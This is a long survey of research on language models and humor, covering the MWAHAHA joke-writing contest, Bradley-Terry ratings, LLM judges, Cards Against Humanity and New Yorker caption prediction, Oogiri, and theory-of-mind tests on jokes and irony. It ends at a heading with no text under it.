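A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the most probable ending to a joke is seldom a surprise. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) reports that models were poor at writing humor but better than crowd workers at editing it out of a text. It attributes this to training models to predict likely text, which makes them good at replacing an odd word with a reasonable one, the opposite of what a joke writer does.

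Training on human preferences can narrow the range of jokes further, because it doesn't reward the model for varying them. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second program learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the model favor answers that the second program scores highly.

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to tell either of two jokes, and people prefer one of them 60 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the developer sets the penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behavior to 0.1, a common value, training to the mathematical optimum raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model then tells the more popular joke 98 percent of the time, although 40 percent of people preferred the other.

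Real training doesn't reach this optimum. Jentzsch and Kersting could also test only the finished ChatGPT, so their count doesn't show how much of the repetition came from this stage. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) reports that two kinds of preference training failed to make a small model funnier after it had already learned from selected jokes. The preferences came from another language model, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of training on human votes.

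The simplest way to get more variety is to raise the sampling temperature, which gives less probable words a better chance but also produces more nonsense. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, combined other methods. They used three models, had them list associations before writing jokes, and sampled from the less probable part of each model's range. This gave them 50 candidates for each joke they needed. They discarded near-duplicates and chose the final joke with a model of audience preferences.

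For *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra instead had two larger models write as six characters, including a cynic, an optimist and an absurdist, which produced 24 jokes per prompt. They trained their small model on the best ten, because training on only the best one could have taught it a single style of joke.

### The MWAHAHA contest

In 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of competitions for language software, included the first contest in general joke writing. SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025) announced the contest, whose name stands for Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate. Programs wrote jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese. In a separate English task, they wrote captions of up to 20 words for short animated images.

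To stop programs from retrieving old jokes, the organizers required each joke to relate to a given news headline or contain two words that rarely appear together. A program that has to fit "walrus" and "mortgage" into one joke, for example, can't reuse a stock joke about a scarecrow. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) reports that 275 of the 300 test items in each language had only a headline, 24 had a headline and two words, and one had only the two words. The final results therefore cover topical jokes almost entirely.

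Voters saw two jokes for the same item and chose the funnier one. Anyone on the internet could vote except entrants, whom Chiruzzo (2026) reminded of this rule in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*. The organizers also hired raters through Prolific, a service that supplies paid study participants, according to MWAHAHA's *Results*.

Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some systems meet weaker opponents than others. The organizers therefore used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each system a single rating and assumes that the gap between two ratings determines how often one beats the other. If system A has rating a and system B has rating b, then on the scale that chess players use:

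P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

Systems with equal ratings each win half the time, and a system with a 400-point lead wins ten times for every loss. Suppose that voters prefer A to B in 60 of 100 votes, and also prefer B to a third system, C, in 60 of 100. Each result gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a gap of about 70 points, so ratings of 1070, 1000 and 930 fit the votes. Voters have never compared A with C, but the 140-point gap predicts that A would win about 69 percent of the time. With dozens of systems, no set of ratings fits every result, so a computer looks for the set that makes the actual votes most probable.

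The prediction for A and C can be wrong. If A writes puns, B writes political jokes and C writes absurd ones, voters might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of three ratings can represent those preferences. A rating also doesn't show how much voters' tastes differ. A system that wins 60 percent of its votes may seem slightly funnier to every voter, or very funny to 60 percent of them and dull to the rest.

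To measure the uncertainty, the organizers repeatedly drew random samples from the votes and recalculated the ratings, which gave a range for each system. Systems shared a rank when the votes could not separate them. Šuppa and colleagues give the official results for the text tasks, in which the baseline was the organizers' own entry:

| Language | Systems | Tied for first | Highest rating | Baseline's rating |
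|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33 | 9 | 1081 (the baseline) | 1081 |
| Spanish | 16 | 2 | 1182 | 1140 |
| Chinese | 21 | 8 | 1120 | 1053 |

*SemEval-2026 Task 1*, the organizers' overview (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026), reports that 37 teams competed and that the baseline tied for first in every task, including the captions. The baseline was Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models from 2025, with simple prompts.

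Many of the systems that tied with the baseline were far more elaborate. Šuppa and colleagues' system planned each joke using theories of humor, including benign violation, and examples from a collection of 98 jokes. It then wrote 12 versions, criticized them and picked one. It had the highest rating in Spanish, but its 42-point lead over the baseline means winning only about 56 percent of votes, and its ratings in English and Chinese were slightly below the baseline's. The team also submitted jokes by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a different model from the baseline's, so the results don't show how much the extra steps contributed.

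In an earlier practice round, reported in *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025), one English system scored 1282, 186 points above the baseline and enough to win about three votes in four. No English system came close to such a lead in the final. Luck may explain part of the difference, because the organizers counted only each entrant's highest-rated submission in the practice round, and the highest of several uncertain ratings tends to be too high.

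The leaderboard ranks only computer systems. Without human jokes about the same headlines for comparison, it doesn't show whether the nine English systems at the top are excellent or mediocre. A Spanish contest at IberLEF later in 2026 also used paired votes on headline jokes and added a task in which programs had to detect automatically written jokes.

### Roasts by comedians and by GPT-4o

A roast is a performance in which comedians insult a guest of honor, who is expected to take it well. For *The Roast of GPT4o* (2026), Lemmens, Genette and colleagues collected roasts from the television channel Comedy Central and had GPT-4o write its own. Participants rated snippets of both without knowing the author, then went through them again and guessed whether a person or the model had written each one. Ratings of the human and GPT-4o snippets did not differ significantly. Both the participants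 and programs designed to detect machine-written text were poor at telling which snippets the model had written.

A roast is a good test of social norms because its insults have to hurt a little without seeming sincere. GPT-4o's roasts evidently did this well enough for people reading them in a survey. The survey found no significant difference, but one may still exist, and a larger survey could detect it.

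Lemmens and colleagues also found that GPT-4o kept returning to particular phrases when imitating comedians. Someone who rates a few snippets may not notice this, and ratings of single jokes can't measure repetition. This may help explain why such ratings can be favorable while comedians complain that the models' material is bland.

### Larger models and machine judges

Human votes cost money, so many researchers have an LLM judge compare the jokes instead. In *Does Bigger Mean Funnier?*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested whether the two methods agree. They had five versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3 write jokes on 50 themes. The versions ranged from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). The LLM judge's votes ranked the five in exact order of size, but human votes showed no significant overall difference between the versions.

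The human raters may have missed a real improvement. On the themes where they agreed, they preferred the largest model, and a result at least that strong would arise by chance 3.9 percent of the time. Agrawal and Mamidi suggest that even the smallest version writes acceptable jokes, so differences in taste hide the remaining gains. But results that appear only in part of the data are less reliable, and the LLM judge had serious faults. The order and length of the jokes strongly influenced its choices, more than they influenced the human raters'. If larger models write longer jokes, the judge could rank the models by size just by preferring longer jokes. LLM judges also give surprisingly high scores to answers unrelated to the prompt, as *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) found with a Japanese comedy game.

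In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) tried to make machine judging more reliable. They required their judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to name the comic mechanism of the winning joke and the faults of the losing one, and they varied the order of the jokes. Nine models wrote jokes for the 300 English MWAHAHA items and 400 other prompts, and the judge compared every pair of jokes for each prompt, for a total of 25,200 votes. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first on both sets, winning 84 percent of its comparisons, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 came second. A second judge, from the Qwen family, agreed with Llama on the order of 34 of the 36 pairs of models in each set.

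Three people also voted on 90 pairs of jokes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.42, and adding Llama's votes raised it only to 0.43. Llama therefore agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other. Agreement between the two LLM judges was slightly higher, at 0.51. These results support using the judge on individual pairs, but 90 pairs of jokes spread over 36 pairs of models are too few to confirm the ranking.

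Parts of the ranking may be unreliable. On the MWAHAHA items, GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 192 points, enough to win three comparisons in four. When people voted in the contest itself, no English system clearly beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller model in the same family, although some entrants used GPT-5. The comparison is loose because the contest systems aren't the same as the bare models, but Agrawal and Mamidi also found that an LLM judge's ratings differed widely where people's differed little or not at all.

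Ajayi and Mitra also entered their own small model, HumorGen-7B, which came third on the 400 prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had trained it on the jokes that Llama 3.3 70B ranked highest, and the same Llama model was the main judge, so HumorGen-7B may simply have learned to produce jokes that Llama ranks highly. The second judge, a Qwen model, does not fully remove this doubt, because another Qwen model had helped write the training jokes.

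### Which jokes, which raters, which stage

In *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor* (Landymore, 2026), former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon recalls telling colleagues that a specially trained version of the company's model Claude clearly hadn't "solved" humor, after they announced that it had. Blind ratings alone could hardly have settled that argument, because a model's score depends on which human jokes its jokes are compared with and who rates them.

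The human jokes in these tests have often been preselected, while the model's have not. *AI Humor Generation* (2025) compared captions by GPT-4o and by a purpose-built system with the five captions that Instagram users had upvoted most for each image. Tikhonov and Ivanov point out that comparisons like this are biased against the model. Gorenz and Schwarz avoided this problem by showing raters random samples of jokes from a model and from online workers, but the workers were weak competition.

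Developers can also generate many jokes and show raters only the best. On average, the best of 50 jokes is better than 98 percent of what its writer produces, so a system that generated 50 and chose perfectly among them would present something close to its best work. A fair comparison would give people and models the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing among them.

The raters differ between studies, as do the jokes. Gorenz and Schwarz used online workers with an average age of 40 for one study and psychology students with an average age of 20 for the other. *AI Humor Generation* recruited at a university, asking for people who identified as Gen Z and liked Instagram captions. Success with such a group shows that a model can write for people whose tastes are common in the internet text it was trained on, but other audiences may be harder to please.

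Gorenz and Schwarz argue for lay raters on the basis that comedy is written for the public, while experts attend to structure that audiences may not notice. Experts have an advantage in judging originality, though, because a rater who has never heard the scarecrow joke will think it is new. In *Navigating the Joke Space*, Amir, Ngo and colleagues (2026) had three professional comedians rate the originality and funniness of 400 jokes by GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4, along with 80 from another system. The best combination of automatic measures based on a million Reddit jokes had a correlation of only 0.40 with the comedians' originality ratings. Software can therefore flag some stale jokes but can't yet replace the comedians' judgment of originality.

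Almost all of these tests use short written jokes, which leave out most of what a comedian does with an audience. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025) describes live shows from 2023 that pitted human comedians against AI. At Comedy Bytes in New York, cartoon avatars delivered machine-written insults, voiced by actors or speech software. The audience at such a show knows which side is the machine, and a good actor can make a weak line funny, so the laughter depends on more than the writing.

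Longer performances also test whether a comedian can build common ground with the audience, for example by returning to an earlier joke. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026) compared two AI stand-up sets of 7 to 12 minutes each. One came from a plain request for a ten-minute show, and the other drew its comedy from the performer's identity as a machine. The audience watched both sets, filled out a survey after each, and then discussed them. Raters could notice repetition and pacing, but without a human comedian in the comparison, the study can only show which way of instructing the model works better.

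Delivery may matter a great deal on stage. *Timing In stand-up Comedy* (Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues, 2026) used software to track performers' movements and audience laughter in 90 filmed stand-up specials. Across 24 topics, performers tended to move less on the topics that got more laughs (a correlation of −0.75), which fits the idea that comedians go still just before a punchline. The correlation doesn't show that standing still causes laughter, since some topics may be funnier and also call for less movement.

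## Tests that compare models' taste with people's

Blind ratings test whether people laugh at a model's jokes. To test whether a model can tell what people find funny, researchers show it jokes that people have already voted on and count how often it picks the winner. A low score is hard to interpret because the model may have misunderstood the jokes, or it may have understood them all and preferred a different one.

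### Cards Against Humanity

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, a black card carries a question or a sentence with a gap, and players respond with the funniest white card in their hand. Many of the cards are obscene. In an online version, a single player sees one black card and ten white ones and picks a favorite. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They left out rounds that took players less than 10 seconds or more than two minutes. They gave each model every hand twice, with the white cards reshuffled.

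The models picked the same card as the player between 13 and 18 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Claude did best, while DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 did worst. All five models scored lower than a crude method that ignored the black card and chose whichever white card had the best winning record in about 84,000 other rounds. That method scored 19.1 percent. A program trained on the same rounds, which also took the black card into account, scored 19.8 percent.

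Both of these methods used data on what the game's players like, which the models did not have. The models were also told to choose the funniest card rather than the card a player would choose. The scores therefore reflect the models' own taste more than their ability to predict someone else's.

Pairs of models agreed with each other between 21 and 45 percent of the time, much more often than they agreed with the players. Fettach and colleagues suggest that the models have converged on a shared sense of humor that differs from people's, and looked for habits that might explain it.

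One habit was favoring cards in certain positions. The order was random, so an unbiased model would pick each of the ten positions equally often, but none did. DeepSeek favored the third card, Grok the last, and Claude the early ones. When the researchers reshuffled a hand, Grok chose the same card 63 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 50 percent, although some of that inconsistency comes from the randomness in how models produce text.

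A preference for certain card positions should have reduced the agreement between models that Fettach and colleagues measured, though they list it as one of the causes. They compared one model's choice from the first shuffle with another model's choice from the second, so two models that always took the third card would have picked the same card only 10 percent of the time.

Subject matter is a better explanation. Cards about bodies and bodily functions made up 31 to 40 percent of the picks by Gemini, DeepSeek, Claude and Grok, compared with 21 percent of the players' picks. These four models also chose more sexual cards than the players did, while GPT-5.2 chose fewer. All five models chose fewer cards than the players did about politics and society (6 to 8 percent of picks, compared with 14) and about identity, such as race or disability (3 to 5 percent, compared with 10). Fettach and colleagues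 suspect that safety training steers models away from these two subjects.

They then tried to predict each model's picks from the white cards' topics and positions alone, without the black card. The predictions were right 36 percent of the time for Grok, 35 for DeepSeek, 34 for Gemini, 24 for Claude and 17 for GPT-5.2. A joke in this game depends on how the white card fits the black one, so many of the picks by Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini had little to do with the joke. Players have the same habit to a lesser degree, since the crude method also predicted their picks without the black card.

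### One player per hand

Only one player judged each hand, so nobody knows how high a score was possible. Suppose 100 people had seen the same ten cards, 25 of them had picked the favorite, and no other card had received more than 15 picks. A program that always chose the favorite would match a randomly chosen player 25 percent of the time, and no program could do better.

Two of these people would agree with each other even less often. The chance that both picked the same card is the sum of the squared shares:

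0.25² + 0.15² + 8 × 0.075² = 0.13

If real hands were like this one, a model that scored between 13 and 18 percent would match players at least as well as they match each other. The high agreement between models would then show only that models are more alike than people are, which is unsurprising given their similar training. Having 50 people judge each of a few hundred real hands would show whether those hands are like this one.

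A model could also have a low average because it shares one group's sense of humor but not another's. Fettach and colleagues checked for this by gender, race, politics and other traits among the 824 players they could identify, and found no sign of it. They had too few players to detect small differences.

Other evidence suggests that people agree little about what is funny. *The Relative Importance of Joke and Audience Characteristics in Eliciting Amusement*, in Psychological Science, reports five studies with between 118 and 54,905 participants. It splits the variation in funniness ratings into three parts: some people rate everything higher, some jokes do better with everyone, and some people like particular jokes that others don't. Individual taste for particular jokes accounted for the most variation, and the joke alone accounted for the least. Someone who knew each joke's average rating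 would therefore still be poor at predicting one person's rating.

An average over many people is easier to predict because individual tastes partly cancel out. The New Yorker's caption contest provides such averages.

### Predicting the New Yorker's voters

Readers send in more than 6,000 captions for each week's cartoon, and visitors to the contest's website rate them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the resulting rankings to build pairs of captions. In the easier pairs, one caption ranked in the top 10 and the other around 1,000th. In the harder pairs, one ranked in the 30s and the other around 305th. The model had to pick the caption that voters preferred, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best earlier result on the easier pairs, from versions of GPT-4, was about 67 percent.

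Zhou and colleagues first improved the information the model received. Of 379 cartoon descriptions written by GPT-4o, 89 contained errors. One described a turtle facing a snake, but the cartoon showed two snakes, one halfway through swallowing an animal. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70 to 73 percent. Adding explanations of both captions by o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, raised it to 76 percent, but adding GPT-4o's own explanations instead lowered it to 71 percent.

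They also told models to act as a typical voter. The best of nine personas, a lawyer in her fifties who grew up in New York reading the magazine, raised GPT-4o's score from 73.5 to 76.5 percent, or by six pairs out of 200. Telling models to act as Bob Mankoff, the cartoon editor who created the contest, made no difference. On a larger set of test pairs, GPT-4o scored only 67.3 percent with the best persona, the explanations and some worked examples, so gains of a few points on 200 pairs shouldn't be given much weight.

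Further training on voters' preferences did work. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 other cartoons. On the easier pairs, it scored 79.4 percent without explanations and 82.4 percent with them. On the harder pairs, the version with explanations scored 63.2 percent, up from 53.9 percent before the training.

A few thousand examples can't have taught GPT-4o much about the world, so it presumably already understood many of the captions but didn't know what these voters liked. It may also have picked up cues, such as length or polish, that have little to do with the cartoon. Testing it on the captions alone would show how much it relies on those cues.

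Five experts, including Mankoff, judged pairs from 50 of the test cartoons:

| | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, trained on voters' preferences | 82% | 63% |
| Average expert | 78% | 62% |
| Best expert | 85% | 68% |
| How often two experts agreed | 77% | 68% |

The trained model predicted the voters' preferences slightly better than the average expert did, and slightly worse than the best one. Corrected for chance, the experts' agreement with one another was a modest 0.36 out of 1 for the easier pairs and 0.23 for the harder ones. A caption ranked 300th out of 6,000 is still in the top 5 percent, so the captions in the harder pairs may differ little in how funny they are. A score of 63 percent on those pairs is about what experts achieve.

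### Teaching a model the steps of a joke

If a model chooses badly because it misses the point of a caption, teaching it to find the point should help. Vural, Kukul and colleagues tried this (*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, 2026) with three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL, which takes the cartoon images as input. Following the theory of incongruity and resolution, they trained the model to find what is odd about the scene and then choose the caption that makes sense of it.

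The training had three stages. The first used discussions among caption writers, editors' analyses, and guides to caption writing. The second used worked analyses that DeepSeek R1 had written to a fixed template and people had checked. One of these is about a cartoon in which a giant amoeba occupies an airplane seat and the man beside it is complaining. The analysis describes the scene, rejects four captions that don't fit it, and selects "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." That caption applies an airline's rule about large passengers to a normally microscopic creature.

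In the last stage, the model learned by trial and error, earning a reward for picking the right caption in the required format. A correct choice could earn more if another language model judged that the reasoning referred to the cartoon's important details and was written in a good style.

Training raised the largest model's score on Hessel and colleagues' caption-ranking task from 55.6 to 76.1 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 62.9 percent, and 21 people without special expertise scored 65.6 percent. The improvement didn't fully carry over to Zhou and colleagues' pairs. On the easier pairs, the trained model scored 62.6 percent, while o3 scored 69.1 percent without this training. On the harder pairs, the trained model scored 50.9 percent, which is no better than chance.

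In Vural and colleagues' results for their smallest model, trial and error helped more than the worked analyses, although they call the analyses the main source of improvement. On ranking, the model started at 55.1 percent. The worked analyses alone raised this to 56.9 percent, trial and error alone raised it to 59.0, and all three stages together raised it to 64.4. On matching captions to cartoons, the analyses added about 4 points and trial and error added 14. Practice at explaining jokes therefore seems to help a model predict votes mostly when it also gets feedback on which captions people chose.

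Their study also included a professional with long experience of the contest, who got every answer right on Hessel and colleagues' tasks but only 60 percent on the easier crowd-ranked pairs and 40 percent on the harder ones. Vural and colleagues explain that experts value originality and craft, while the crowd prefers accessible captions. The professional may have remembered some of the answers to Hessel and colleagues' tasks, since the magazine had published the finalists. The round scores of 60 and 40 percent suggest that the professional judged very few pairs, and Zhou and colleagues' five experts did much better. Still, the 40 percent score isn't good evidence that the professional doesn't understand New Yorker captions.

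### Oogiri

*Oogiri* is a Japanese comedy game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. Several websites run it as a contest with votes. For *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Ritsu Sakabe and colleagues took 200 prompts from two such sites and assembled eight answers to each. Three were by people, with the most, a middling number and the fewest votes. Three were by models trying to be funny. The other two were a deliberately serious answer by GPT-4.1 and a popular answer that someone had written for a completely different prompt. Japanese speakers rated how funny each answer was from 0 to 4, with four people per answer, and the three models did the same:

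| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, middling | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| By Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| By GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| By Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| Written for another prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
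| Deliberately serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

People rated all three models' answers below the middling human ones. GPT-4.1 and Claude rated those answers above the best human ones, and Gemini rated its own answers level with the best human ones. The models could tell when an answer wasn't meant to be funny, but they hardly distinguished good jokes from bad ones. Their funniness ratings correlated with people's at only 0.17 to 0.27.

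The raters also scored each answer for qualities such as novelty, clarity and what the researchers call empathy, or how easily a reader can relate to it. People's funniness ratings correlated most closely with empathy, while the models' correlated most closely with novelty. One prompt asked for a line to say while tearing up a coupon. The top human answer was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" The reader can imagine a mourner being appalled to receive a voucher for their next visit. GPT-4.1 answered "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?", which is unexpected but hard to imagine anyone thinking as they tear up a coupon. People rated the human answer 3.0 for empathy and GPT-4.1's answer 1.25.

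A preference for novelty over empathy could be a matter of taste, but the models' high relevance scores for answers to the wrong prompt are harder to excuse that way. People gave these answers 0.94 out of 4 for relevance, while GPT-4.1 gave them 2.62 and Gemini 3.20. Whether an answer is relevant to its prompt is close to a question of fact, and the models often got it wrong. They may have invented connections, much as models find puns in sentences that contain none.

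*Oogiri-Master* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025) reports a result much more favorable to models. The study used a site that hides vote counts until voting ends, so early leaders can't attract more votes just by leading. Voters there disagree a great deal. A typical prompt drew 96 answers and 172 votes, and the winning answer got only about 10 votes.

The test had five tasks with 100 prompts each, and 21 paid online workers answered every question by majority vote. They averaged 68.7 percent over the five tasks. Claude Opus 4 averaged exactly the same, and GPT-5 averaged 67.6 percent. Two of the tasks show where people and models differed:

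| Choosing a popular answer over... | Online workers | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a popular answer to another prompt | 95% | 83% | 90% |
| an answer to the same prompt that got no votes | 59% | 70% | 65% |

The online workers could tell almost perfectly which answer belonged to the prompt, and they did this better than both models. But they were barely better than chance at guessing which answers the site's voters liked. Both models predicted the voters' choices better, though with only 100 prompts per task, that lead could be luck. Murakami and colleagues suggest that the workers differed from the site's users in age and interests.

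### One audience's votes and another's

Tikhonov and Ivanov, who entered the MWAHAHA contest, tested how well knowledge of one audience applies to another. To build the model that chose their jokes, they had a language model list how the jokes in many pairs differed, then grouped the differences into 17 features, such as a clear punchline, few words, or dark humor. For any new pair, a language model judges which joke has more of each feature. A simple statistical model then learns how much each feature matters to a particular audience.

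They did this for three audiences. One was Reddit users voting on posted jokes, and another was paid raters recruited through the company Scale AI. The third was visitors to Humor Arena, a website where people compare one-liners written by models. The table shows how often each version picked the joke that people preferred:

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
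|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The version trained on Reddit was right 83 percent of the time about Reddit but close to chance about the other two audiences. A developer who tested it only on Reddit would think it had learned what people in general find funny.

Differences in taste can't fully explain the table, because the version trained on paid raters' judgments did better on Reddit than on those judgments. Reddit votes also depend on when a joke appeared and how many people saw it, as Tikhonov and Ivanov note, so a model trained on them may learn things unrelated to humor. The three groups also judged different jokes, so isolating taste would require giving them all the same ones.

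Tikhonov and Ivanov also asked a language model directly which joke in each pair was better. It agreed with people 41 percent of the time on Reddit, 32 percent for the paid raters and 37 percent on Humor Arena. Choices unrelated to people's taste should agree about half the time. Reversing the model's choices would have given 68 percent for the paid raters, better than the version trained on those raters. Either the model tended to pick the jokes people liked less, or some of its replies were unusable and counted as errors. In the first case, it must have detected something about the jokes, since random choices would not consistently favor the losing one.

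In *Who Laughs with Whom?*, Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2026) grouped voters in the game Oogiri by their voting records and found that the groups had distinct preferences. Language models' choices resembled those of particular groups, and instructing a model to take on a persona could bring its choices closer to one group's. A model that disagrees with the average voter may therefore agree quite well with some voters.

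### Misunderstanding or different taste?

People often know that a friend will love a joke they find dull. To see whether a model can do the same, a tester has to ask it to predict someone else's choice when its own would differ. Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, did this with GPT-4o as the judge and Claude Opus 4.5 as the player. They used the family edition of the game, partly so that safety rules wouldn't interfere, and offered two white cards at a time. After repeated checks, they kept only the 244 hands on which the two models consistently preferred opposite cards.

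On the 147 hands set aside for testing, Claude's own favorite matched GPT-4o's only 0.7 percent of the time, which was almost certain given how the hands were selected. When the instructions told Claude to choose what a judge would prefer, it picked GPT-4o's favorite 19.0 percent of the time, and when they named GPT-4o as the judge, 25.9 percent. Claude was still mostly choosing its own favorites. Examples of GPT-4o's past choices raised the figure to 72.8 percent, and adding GPT-4o's reasons raised it to 82.3 percent. Zhou and colleagues found much the same with human voters, where examples of the audience's choices helped a lot more than a description of the audience, which made little difference.

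All the examples in the experiment came from hands on which the models disagreed, so Claude could have succeeded by learning to pick whichever card it found less funny, without learning anything specific about GPT-4o. Including hands on which they agreed would rule this out.

A similar test with human audiences could show whether a model misunderstands jokes or only has different taste. It would need jokes that many people from two different groups had rated, so that the testers knew how much the members of each group agree. The model would first answer questions about what each joke means, then predict each group's favorites, with and without examples of that group's earlier choices. If the model only has different taste, it should answer the questions correctly, and the examples should make its predictions nearly as accurate as disagreement within the group allows. Its predictions should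 also differ between the groups. If it misunderstands the jokes, the examples should help much less, and its wrong predictions should be concentrated among the jokes it explained wrongly.

Models can also learn shortcuts from examples. On the Oogiri site that hides its votes, popular answers averaged 14 characters and unpopular ones 16. Murakami and colleagues raised GPT-5's average from 67.6 to 69.8 percent just by giving it simple measurements such as length. The test would therefore need many pairs in which the longer joke won.

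## Experiments on irony, jokes and theory of mind

A language model that explains the hunters joke correctly may have worked out what the surviving hunter wrongly believed, or it may only have learned what people tend to write about such jokes. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* reviews research in which people's understanding of irony correlates with theory of mind. Researchers have looked for the same link in models, first by comparing test scores and more recently by switching off parts of them.

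### Jokes about minds and jokes about words

Many jokes can be understood without theory of mind. In an example from *The Relationship between Semantic Joke and Idiom Comprehension in Adolescents with Autism*, two cannibals are eating a clown, and one asks the other, "Does this taste funny to you?" Anyone who knows both meanings of "funny" can get the joke without considering what either cannibal believes.

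Psychologists who test patients separate jokes that depend on a character's state of mind from jokes that don't. *A Theory of Mind investigation into the appreciation of visual jokes*, a study of schizophrenia, used 63 cartoons without captions. In 31 of them, the viewer had to see that a character didn't know something, held a false belief or was deceiving someone. The other 32 showed slapstick or odd behavior. Brain scans give some support to this division. Chan and Lavallee (2015), in *Temporo-parietal and fronto-parietal lobe contributions to theory of mind and executive control*, linked regions associated with theory of mind to jokes in which the listener has to infer a missing step, and treated jokes that depend on an ambiguity as a separate type.

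A high score on puns is not evidence that a model represents minds. *A Complexity Science Account of Humor* reports that people found visual puns funnier when getting them required theory of mind, so a test of wordplay alone may also leave out some of the funnier jokes.

### Choosing the punchline

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) compared seven models with 374 people on seven kinds of language that can't be understood from the literal words alone, including white lies, indirect requests, metaphor, irony and jokes. Experts wrote 20 to 40 multiple-choice questions for each kind. In one irony question, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The options are that he doesn't want to listen to them, that he enjoys the fighting, that the air conditioning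 is a relief, and that he has remembered his wife's birthday.

In the joke questions, the model had to pick the funniest ending. In one, Martha buys a whole chocolate pie, and the attendant asks whether to cut it into four pieces or eight. The right answer is "Four pieces, please; I'm on a diet." To get the joke, the reader has to know that cutting a pie doesn't change the amount and see that Martha thinks it does. In another, a famous French mime has died, and the right ending is a doctor's remark that "He went quietly." That joke requires only knowing both meanings of the phrase, so a single humor score combines jokes that depend on understanding what someone believes with jokes that depend only on wordplay.

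The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, picked the right ending 55 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing among five options. When it was wrong, it chose a slapstick ending, such as the attendant squirting cream in Martha's face, much more often than endings that weren't funny. The models as a group did worst on jokes, irony and replies that dodge a question. Hu and colleagues point out that in all three the speaker breaks the listener's expectations, and suggest that the models may not have represented those expectations.

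Those scores are out of date. Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, adapted the joke, irony and metaphor questions to Slovene. GPT-5 picked the right punchline every time and got 96 to 97 percent of the irony questions right, while four smaller open models scored between 42 and 78 percent on the jokes. Many questions still resembled the English originals, which may have been in GPT-5's training data. The rewritten ones would have been harder to answer from memory. For example, the mime joke doesn't work in Slovene, so the translators replaced it with one about two clowns who are fired for theft and leave "without a circus", which also means without a fuss.

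Even a perfect score doesn't show how a model reached its answers, which Hu and colleagues investigated in two further experiments. When they removed the story and left only the remark and the question, accuracy fell more on irony than on any other task they tested this way, for both people and models. The models had evidently been using the story. But when the researchers shuffled the words of the stories, the models still did reasonably well on most tasks. Word order shows who did what to whom, so a model that can do without it may be relying on individual words. For example, "fighting" near "pleasant" is enough to suggest that the father doesn't mean what he says.

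A shortcut like this fails when the only difference lies in the speaker's mind. "What lovely weather," said in a downpour, is ironic from a bride and sincere from a farmer after months of drought, but a rule that pairs praise with rain would call both remarks ironic. (The sarcasm detector in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) accordingly checks for a mismatch in one module and for the speaker's likely state of mind in another.)

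Hu and colleagues leave two explanations open. The models may have no theory of mind and rely on verbal cues. Or they may have learned a rough version of it, because text is full of people's beliefs and wishes, and a model that tracks them can predict the text better. The first explanation is awkward for psychology, because if verbal cues are enough for a model to understand irony, they may also account for some of how people understand it.

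### Irony and faux pas

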